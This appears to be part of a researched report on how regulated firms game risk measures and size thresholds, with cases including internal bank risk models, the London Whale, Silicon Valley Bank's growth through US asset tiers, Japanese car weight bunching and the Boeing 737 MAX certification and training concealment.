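Some fall was expected because the Committee had designed the formula to reward adoption, so the differences between banks are more informative. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where each supervisor had many such banks to oversee. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose beforehand only at those that had not adopted the models, and it fell at weakly capitalised banks that had adopted them.

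In the United States, the economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank in the syndicate estimates the risk of the same loan, so the design resembles the German one. Banks with less capital estimated lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged.

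Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng studied trading, where mistakes come to light much sooner. Banks report *value at risk* for their trading books, a loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed that figure two or three times in 250 trading days. From the fifth time, the rules raise its capital requirement. The researchers compared reported figures with daily results at large North American and European banks. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the following quarter. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

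These studies use different data and reach the same conclusion about thinly capitalised banks, so a flaw specific to the German register is unlikely to explain it.

### The London Whale

A change of model at JPMorgan in 2012 is the best-documented case, because a US Senate subcommittee obtained the bank's internal records. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives through a trader whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale. In January, the office's value at risk exceeded an internal limit. Late that month the office adopted a new model, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million although the positions were no safer. This ended the breach, and the traders then enlarged their positions. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

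JPMorgan's own review found that the model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank returned to the old model in May and roughly doubled the value at risk it had published for the first quarter.

A motive can make an error less likely to be caught. Staff who wanted a lower figure had little reason to ask why the new model produced one. The lower figure immediately helped the desk with the bank's own limit, not with a capital rule, so the case also shows a trading desk misleading its managers much as a bank can mislead a supervisor. Colliard (2015) uses the case to illustrate this parallel in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*.

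### How much of the variation is real?

Banks' risk weights differ widely, partly because some banks hold safer assets than others. In a 2013 review of more than 100 large banks, the Basel Committee concluded that differences in portfolios accounted for up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors. The Committee also asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but their estimates of how risky each one was differed. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of estimates alone could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although for most banks the effect was within one point.

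This is evidence against the idea that modelled risk weights are made up. It is consistent with the German results, though, because banks that all understated default risk by a quarter would still agree with one another. The bias would show up only in a comparison with actual defaults, or with estimates that don't affect capital.

### Floors, limits and inspections

The Committee's main remedy, agreed in 2017, is an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its capital requirement, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, then rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

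The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, but a bank whose models give €85 billion can still adjust them to give as little as €72.5 billion. Once a bank is at the floor, further adjustments don't lower its capital requirement. The requirement then depends on the standard weights, which restores some of the old incentive to lend to the developer instead of the supermarket.

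The 2017 agreement also restricts the models. Banks may no longer use the advanced version for large companies or other banks, and may not enter a default probability below 0.05% for any company. That minimum would have done little in Germany, where the quarter of loans rated safest had an average estimated default probability of 0.06% and an actual default rate almost nine times as high.

Between 2017 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations of banks' models and required corrections that raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models it examined. A supervisor with enough specialists can evidently find problems that the original approvals missed, but the exercise took four years.

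Colliard would rather penalise a bank when its losses are improbably large under its own model. Regulators already do this for trading, but it is much harder for loans, because a forecast takes a year to test and few loans default. Penalties do not work for extreme losses, because a regulator cannot fine a bank that has already collapsed.

Basel III's leverage ratio requires banks to hold capital worth at least 3% of their total exposure, and calculating it needs no risk models. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England examined 2006 data on about 100 large banks and found that a simple ratio of equity to assets distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. The simple ratio also depends on honest accounts, and Mariathasan and Merrouche cite evidence that American banks overvalued their property-related assets during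 the crisis.

In Colliard's theoretical model, a leverage ratio can even encourage misreporting. It restrains the safest banks, which would otherwise lend the most for each euro of capital. Loans become scarcer and interest rates rise, so riskier banks have more to gain from an optimistic risk model that lets them lend more. A study of European banks by Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith found that banks close to the limit took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. This suggests that the ratio is worth having despite the side effect. Nobody can yet test the output floor this way, because banks are still phasing it in.

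### The rules in late 2026

American regulators have never relied on banks' own models as heavily as European regulators have. The largest American banks calculate their capital requirements under both the standard approach and their own models, and must meet the stricter result (Holland & Knight, 2026). For credit risk, this works like an output floor of 100%. In March 2026 the regulators proposed replacing both calculations with a single, more detailed standard formula. This would end the use of internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). Banks could still use models for trading, without an output floor. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), they would need approval for each trading desk.

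The overhaul that would abolish the models is also expected to cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 4.8%, according to Aschettino and Pippett in *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The US leverage ratio stays, but regulators reduced the extra buffer for the largest banks in 2025.

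Britain will apply its version of the rules from January 2027, with a floor that starts at 60% and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays expects its risk-weighted assets to rise, while Lloyds expects to benefit. The Bank of England has also proposed lower capital requirements for the largest domestic lenders, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

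The European Union has had an output floor since January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, but banks can use several kinds of temporary relief until the end of 2032. The EU is considering changes, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that making the temporary relief permanent would cut capital requirements the most by 2033.

Part of that relief concerns companies without a credit rating. When a bank calculates its floor, it may give such a company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates, using its own model, that the company's probability of default is no more than 0.5%. A bank that lowers its estimate for an unrated company from 0.55% to 0.45% therefore reduces both its modelled capital requirement and the floor meant to limit how far that requirement can fall.

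## Thresholds set by size: bank assets and vehicle weight

A bank that estimates its own borrowers' risk can understate that risk more easily than it can understate its total assets, which it publishes every quarter and auditors check. Under American law, how strictly regulators supervise a bank depends mainly on its total assets, and Japan's fuel-economy rules use a car's weight in a similar way. Firms can adjust their assets or their cars' weight to qualify for looser rules. But a size threshold can also fail when no firm does this, either because lawmakers change the threshold or because size is a poor guide to danger. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, had grown past two thresholds without slowing down.

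### How the line moved from $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Banks above it had to meet stricter capital and liquidity standards and undergo stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Many of the same rules therefore applied to a regional bank with $51 billion and to a bank with $800 billion.

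Regional banks lobbied for a higher threshold. In 2015 SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, wrote to a Senate committee that his bank, which then had about $40 billion in assets, posed little risk. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion (Federal Register, 2026, footnote). The Fed used that power in rules it adopted in 2019. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), a Cleveland Fed study, sets out the resulting tiers.

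| Tier | Total assets | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Below the large-bank tiers | Under $100 billion | None of those below |
| Category IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed stress test every two years; some liquidity requirements |
| Category III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Fed stress test every year; the bank's own stress test every two years; a further leverage ratio; tighter liquidity requirements |
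| Category II | $700 billion or more | Both stress tests every year; stricter liquidity requirements; capital must reflect gains and losses on bonds available for sale |
| Category I | The eight US banks that regulators consider important to the global system | Extra capital and loss-absorbing debt |

Total assets determine the category for most banks, but other criteria can put a bank in a higher one. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms* (2019) lists four, including cross-border activity and short-term wholesale funding.

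The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019) records the arguments at the time. Regulators and other supporters said the changes matched the rules more closely to the risk each bank posed. Opponents feared that the added risk would cost society more than the changes saved, and that most of the savings would go to the banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank's growth

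SVB's parent company passed the old threshold of $50 billion in assets in 2017, shortly before Congress raised it. The bank's customers were mainly technology start-ups and their investors, who raised record sums in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of the money at the bank. The company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $116 billion a year later and $211 billion at the end of 2021.

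Most of this growth happened while SVB was below the large-bank tiers. The Fed assigns tiers using a bank's average assets over four quarters, so SVB entered Category IV only in mid-2021. Because of transition periods, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

The bank put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds. The issuers were very unlikely to default, but the bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% and new bonds start paying 4%, the old one is worth about 80% of its face value. By the end of 2022, SVB had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its equity as long as it did not sell the bonds.

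On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion for the day after, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. Most customers had far more in their accounts than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covers, so they had good reason to withdraw it quickly. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the government protected all its deposits under an exception meant for threats to the whole financial system, although SVB's assets were about $40 billion below the threshold Congress had set in 2018.

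### What the Federal Reserve concluded

In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's board and managers first, for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little about the ones they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

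The review's last main conclusion was that the 2019 tiering rules and a shift in supervisory policy had lowered standards, added complexity and made supervisors less assertive. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

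*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejects the criticism of the 2018 reform. It points instead to inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. Those increases caused the losses on SVB's bonds, but they affected every American bank, and most survived.

The argument has since become more political. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's head of supervision, commissioned another review from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences. In its initial findings, in September 2026, the firm blamed SVB's failure on a "culture of risk aversion" among Fed supervisors and not on deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, points out that the firm based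 these findings on a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned the firm's independence because of its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules, which Bowman had voted for. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, instead blames decisions by the Fed's own board.

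SVB's tier influenced how closely the Fed watched it as well as which rules applied, so slow supervisors and light rules are not really competing explanations. SVB had a small supervisory team until it approached Category IV. By the time a larger team took over in 2021, the bank had already bought many of the bonds.

### Would the stricter liquidity rule have caught the problem?

The most specific dispute is about the liquidity coverage ratio. Under this rule, a bank must own enough assets that it can quickly turn into cash to cover the withdrawals expected in 30 days of stress:

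liquid assets ÷ expected net outflow over 30 days ≥ 100%

SVB was exempt from the liquidity requirement under the 2019 rules. Soon after it failed, Bill Nelson, chief economist at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, argued from public figures that it would have met the requirement anyway. But the Fed's review, which could use confidential data, estimated that under the pre-2019 rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

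The Fed had better data, but a shortfall at an exempt bank doesn't show how that bank would have behaved under the rule. SVB would presumably have adjusted to comply. Many of its bonds were mortgage securities from government-sponsored companies, which the rule caps at 40% of a bank's liquid assets. It could have replaced some of them with cash or short-term Treasury bills, which barely lose value when rates rise. But it could also have bought ten-year Treasury bonds, which count in full at market price, and then it would have lost about as much money.

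The rule is also based on a much slower run than SVB's. For ordinary companies' uninsured deposits, the assumed withdrawals are generally no more than 40% in 30 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all deposits in two days. Applying the rule might have alerted supervisors sooner and left SVB with a safer mix of assets, but it could not have provided enough cash to meet the run.

Stress tests might not have helped either. The Fed's main scenario in 2022 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. Testing SVB earlier could therefore have reassured supervisors about the same bonds whose losses led to its failure.

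### What total assets measure

Regulators use size because the damage from a failure generally grows with it, as the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* explains. Size is a much weaker guide to the chance of failure. Fifth Third, with about $207 billion of assets, was in the same tier as SVB and almost the same size, but it did not suffer a run in the spring of 2023. The important differences were who the depositors were, how much of their money was uninsured and how the bank had invested it. The additional criteria in the 2019 rules did not directly measure any of these.

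A better proxy was possible, but adding criteria would sacrifice some of the advantages of a simple asset threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* argues that such a threshold is objective and transparent and leaves little room for regulatory arbitrage. Its briefing *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* adds that the threshold is inexpensive, provided that larger banks are also more complex and interconnected. Regulators need no model to apply it, and banks have little room to dispute the result. German banks could report a lower default probability than another bank did for the same borrower, but no bank can claim to have $90 billion of assets when its audited accounts show $110 billion. Lawmakers who set tiers for AI models by training compute hope for much the same advantage (see "Tiers for the most capable AI models").

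A simple size threshold also doesn't stop supervisors from looking at other risks. SVB reported its unrealised losses in its published accounts, so examiners could see them without the bank being in a higher tier.

### Banks that stop just short of the line

Other banks did hold back their growth. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found bunching, an unusual concentration of banks, just below both the $10 billion and the $50 billion asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act. They used it to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that stays at $49 billion gives up the profit from growing, so the amount of bunching indicates how much profit banks would give up to avoid the extra duties.

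Alvero and colleagues estimate that the rules cost a bank just above $50 billion in assets about $4.2 million a year, or 0.52% of its profits, which they compare to the cost of hiring 52 compliance officers. Only about $1 million of this came from the duties that began at $50 billion, and the rest came from those that began at $10 billion. Most surveys had suggested much higher costs. The researchers also estimate that the rules reduced the output of companies that depend on bank loans by only 0.02%.

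The Cleveland Fed study used data from 2016 to 2023 to examine what happened when the thresholds changed. Before the change, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, compared with the half expected from an even spread. Once the $50 billion threshold was gone, the pile-up shrank and banks grew past that size about twice as often. A new pile-up appeared below $100 billion, especially around $90 billion, and a weaker one appeared below $250 billion. This difference fits the rules, because crossing $100 billion brings new kinds of duties, whereas crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones.

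Few banks are this large, so evidence about the new thresholds is limited. Five banks grew past $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before. Pandemic aid and inflation were also increasing deposits at the time.

Small banks offer a cleaner test. The Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods, imposed heavier duties on banks with at least $250 million in assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes significant bunching below that size from 1996 to 2004 but none from 1986 to 1993, before the threshold mattered. This suggests that banks were avoiding the heavier duties, rather than simply favouring a round number.

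Stopping short of a threshold is not necessarily bad for safety. If a bank that stays at $95 billion fails, it does somewhat less damage than if it had grown. The drawbacks are the useful loans it doesn't make and the way the threshold distorts its later growth. Banks nearing $10 billion tended to slow their deposit growth and then cross the line by buying other banks, perhaps because a bigger business let them spread the cost of the new duties.

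### Proposals to raise the lines again

A threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter over time even if no one decides to tighten it. A bank that had $90 billion in assets when the 2019 rules appeared and grew only as fast as the American economy would now have about $128 billion and be in Category IV. In January 2026 Bowman suggested tying the thresholds to nominal GDP, which reflects both growth and inflation. That would raise them by 41.8%, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis on the news site Risk.net. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold would become about $355 billion, and five banks would leave Category III.

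This is a reasonable correction for drift, but size remains a weak proxy for risk. With a threshold of $142 billion, SVB would still have been in Category IV, while Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets when it failed two days after SVB, would have been below all the large-bank tiers.

In October, Bowman said the Fed would consider new thresholds later in the year. These would let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. On 1 December, the Fed was still considering an automatic update every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A House bill, the *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would index statutory thresholds. Automatic updates might also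 reduce lobbying by giving firms fewer occasions to ask for changes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* notes that once Congress draws a line, firms lobby to move it or keep it.

Other proposals go well beyond indexing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" on risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* reports that the number of banks covered would fall from 38 to 8. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wants to require banks to submit information on how the agency could wind them up only once they reach $100 billion, double the current threshold.

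According to Orrick, one change proposed in March 2026 would tighten the rules by making banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, after a five-year phase-in. SVB had about $2.5 billion of such losses at the end of 2022. The rule would not cover bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity, on which SVB's unrealised losses were six times as large.

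### Japanese cars that gained weight

A bank that stays small to avoid a threshold at least does not become more dangerous. Japan's fuel-economy rules, however, gave carmakers a reason to make cars heavier, which increased fuel use and the danger to other people on the road.

The government sets a fuel-economy target for each band of vehicle weight, with easier targets for heavier cars. A carmaker's average fuel economy across all its sales must meet the average of its cars' targets. Under the standard in force until the end of the 2000s, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 km per litre for one at 1,520 kg. A maker with a 1,480 kg model could therefore add 40 kg and get a target about 19% lower, while losing only a little actual fuel economy.

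Ito and Sallee (2018) measured the response in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, using data on every model configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 a year. They used the standard bunching method with 10 kg bands, and adjusted the smooth curve so that the extra cars at each step came from the weights just below it.

In a 2014 working-paper version, Ito and Sallee found 3.75 times as many cars at 1,520 kg as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. The pile-ups were in the exact 10 kg bands where the target dropped, so makers could evidently control weight very precisely. When the government introduced a new schedule with different steps in 2009, the pile-ups moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain by engineering needs.

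About 10% of models gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg. This may be an underestimate, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

The working paper also estimates the cost of the extra danger. A heavier car protects its own occupants but is more likely to kill someone else in a crash. Earlier research had found that an extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) raised the chance that a car would be involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kg, the increase is about 0.022 percentage points. Multiplying that by $9.3 million, a standard value for preventing one death, gives a cost of about $2,000 per car. If 10% of the five million cars sold each year were affected, the total would be about $1 billion a year. This figure is rough, partly because the 10% is a share of models, not sales, and it excludes the cost of the additional fuel.

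The steps were meant to even out the cost of compliance, since a single target for all cars would be cheap for makers of small cars to meet and very expensive for makers of large ones. In the study's simulations, weight-based targets saved fuel more efficiently than a single target when firms could not trade credits. A single target with trading did better still, because a maker of large cars could pay a maker of small ones to save the fuel, and no maker would gain from adding weight.

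### American cars that became trucks

The United States long had one fuel-economy standard for cars and an easier one for light trucks, a category that includes many vans and sport utility vehicles. For the 2005 model year, a maker's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks 21. That year Subaru raised the ground clearance of its Outback sedan and wagon enough for them to qualify as trucks. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which most buyers saw as a small car, qualified because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat load floor.

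Reclassifying a car as a truck could help an automaker meet the fuel economy standards for both fleets. A model that gets 24 miles per gallon lowers the average of a car fleet that must reach 27.5, but raises the average of a truck fleet that must reach 21.

Many buyers wanted larger vehicles, so not every new light truck was a car redesigned to qualify as a truck. But whatever the reason for the shift, it lowers the average fuel economy required of the whole fleet. Under the 2005 standards, if light trucks grow from 20% to 50% of sales, that average falls from about 25.9 to 23.8 miles per gallon, even though the separate standards for cars and trucks stay the same. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2012) shows that the shift to light trucks left the sales-weighted American standard little changed after 1983.

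American targets now also depend on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its wheels. The target falls smoothly as the footprint grows, so there is no threshold for cars to cluster around, but a maker can still get an easier target by moving the wheels further apart. Makers have had less reason to do this since 2025, when Congress cut the fine for missing the standards to zero.

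## Aircraft hazard categories and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators classify system failures by how much harm each would do in flight, which is much harder to measure than a car's weight or a bank's total assets. The manufacturer grades every failure it can foresee, and the grade determines how reliable the system must be. The grade often depends on an assumption about how the pilots would react. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a wrong assumption about pilots' reactions gave a piece of flight-control software too low a grade. Boeing staff also hid a change to the same software from the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

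### How engineers grade a failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, recognises four grades of failure.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Analysis and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No numerical analysis |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Analysis of possible failures, often without detailed numbers |
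| Hazardous | Crew may not cope; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | Detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Detailed analysis; no single failure may be enough to cause it |

The grade can determine whether a system needs a second sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. That is acceptable for a single sensor if the result is graded major, but 100 times too often if it is graded hazardous. When software acts only if two such sensors agree, both must fail together to produce that result. If the failures are independent, the chance of that in any one hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is low enough even for the catastrophic grade.

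The manufacturer proposes the hazard category. The FAA either reviews it or authorises the manufacturer's employees to review it on the agency's behalf. This resembles the European system for medical devices, in which manufacturers pay the certifiers but do not employ them.

The FAA also approved the MAX as a changed version of the 737 it had first certified in 1967, rather than as a new aircraft, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts that it had changed or that the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of separate changes. America's 510(k) route for medical devices has the same weakness.

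### MCAS and the four-second assumption

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version activated only in a tight, high-speed turn that airline pilots would hardly ever fly, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

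Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS switched on when it shouldn't, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes that assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing graded the failure as major in normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would notice the aircraft's nose dropping, pull back on the control column and correct the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to its motor.

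Boeing graded the same failure as hazardous outside the range of normal flight, which should have limited it to once in 10 million hours. But Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time, and multiplied the probability of the failure by that fraction. The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as allowed for a failure graded as major, the less severe category. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of FAA guidance, which provided the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests.

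The assessment also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily.

The four-second response time came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting its use for airline pilots. In FAA experiments, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to respond to malfunctions, and a NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allowed. The three-second part dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. Manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

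In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency.

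### A stronger system with the same grade

Flight tests later showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, so it could now operate at almost any speed the aircraft flew. Because the tail has less effect at low speed, Boeing also raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the old version stopped after about two seconds, before the pilots were expected to respond. The new version could keep going for more than nine seconds. The movement would reach about 1.1 degrees if a pilot responded in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

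The change also removed a safeguard. The first version of MCAS activated only if the aircraft was turning hard enough to produce a high g-force and its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now activate the system.

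According to the NTSB, Boeing reconsidered the grade by having pilots try the new version in a simulator, and decided that the failure was still major. But the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. A real sensor failure would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. A real crew would therefore have to deal with several problems at once, instead of the single obvious one that the test pilots faced.

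The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that Boeing had not consistently updated other safety documents. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered among several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Nobody had marked MCAS for special study of how pilots would interact with it. Some FAA staff knew about the system, but the reviewers believed that if the agency's specialists had understood the details, it would probably have demanded further analysis.

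### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, landed safely.

A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots used the switches against each movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

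The FAA responded by telling pilots to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if this happened. In an analysis that the House committee released a year later, the agency estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the design. It reached even this figure by assuming that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

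On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but it was still badly out of position, and the wheel for moving it by hand becomes very hard to turn at high speed. They apparently restored the power. Five seconds after they used the electric switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

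The crashes had causes besides faulty software. Indonesia's final report also blamed a repair shop for miscalibrating the sensor and the airline for letting the aircraft fly again after the trouble on its previous flight. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB objected that the final report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power while the aircraft gained speed.

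But a good crew's ability to survive a failure is not enough to classify it as major. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost unless the pilots respond correctly. To keep the chance of a crash below 1 in a billion per hour, crews must respond incorrectly no more than once in 10,000 sensor failures. Two of the three crews described above lost control. Three flights are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they make a rate as low as one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

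Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. Boeing redesigned MCAS to be less powerful and to use both sensors (Fortune, *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes*, 2024). The new version can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle. The FAA (2021) lists the original system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation as separate safety problems.

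### How the FAA sets the training level

A different part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to another. It compares the two versions and assigns a training level from A, the lightest, to E. At Level B, a pilot can complete the course on a tablet in a few hours. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and the airline also loses the pilot's working time.

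The training level depends on how different the new aircraft is to fly, not on how badly a system could fail. Pilots might therefore need more training for a harmless but unfamiliar control and none for a dangerous part they never touch.

Airlines that already flew the 737 could save a lot of money if the MAX stayed at Level B, and this was one of Boeing's main selling points against Airbus. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The discount would have cost Boeing $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

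### What Boeing staff withheld

In a settlement with the Justice Department (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set the training level. In June 2015, Boeing staff had told the group, accurately at the time, that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and informed the FAA staff assessing the aircraft's safety, but not the group. In August 2016 the group, unaware of the change, provisionally chose Level B training.

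The two technical pilots apparently did not know either. That November, the senior of the two noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected the mistake. A week later, the senior pilot asked the group to leave MCAS out of its report on the MAX, saying that it operated outside normal flight conditions, which he now knew was untrue. He repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, in July, required only Level B training. Neither the report nor the manuals for American airlines mentioned MCAS.

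The hazard grade and the training level were therefore wrong for different reasons. Boeing's engineers chose the grade using an assumption that the FAA's own guidance encouraged, and the company told the agency's safety staff that MCAS now worked at low speeds. For the grade, the evidence points mainly to poor judgment and incomplete work. The training level was wrong because two technical pilots, who knew that the FAA was relying on outdated information, kept quiet to protect a cheaper result. Requiring better evidence about reaction times might have corrected the grade, but it would not have stopped the pilots from withholding what they knew.

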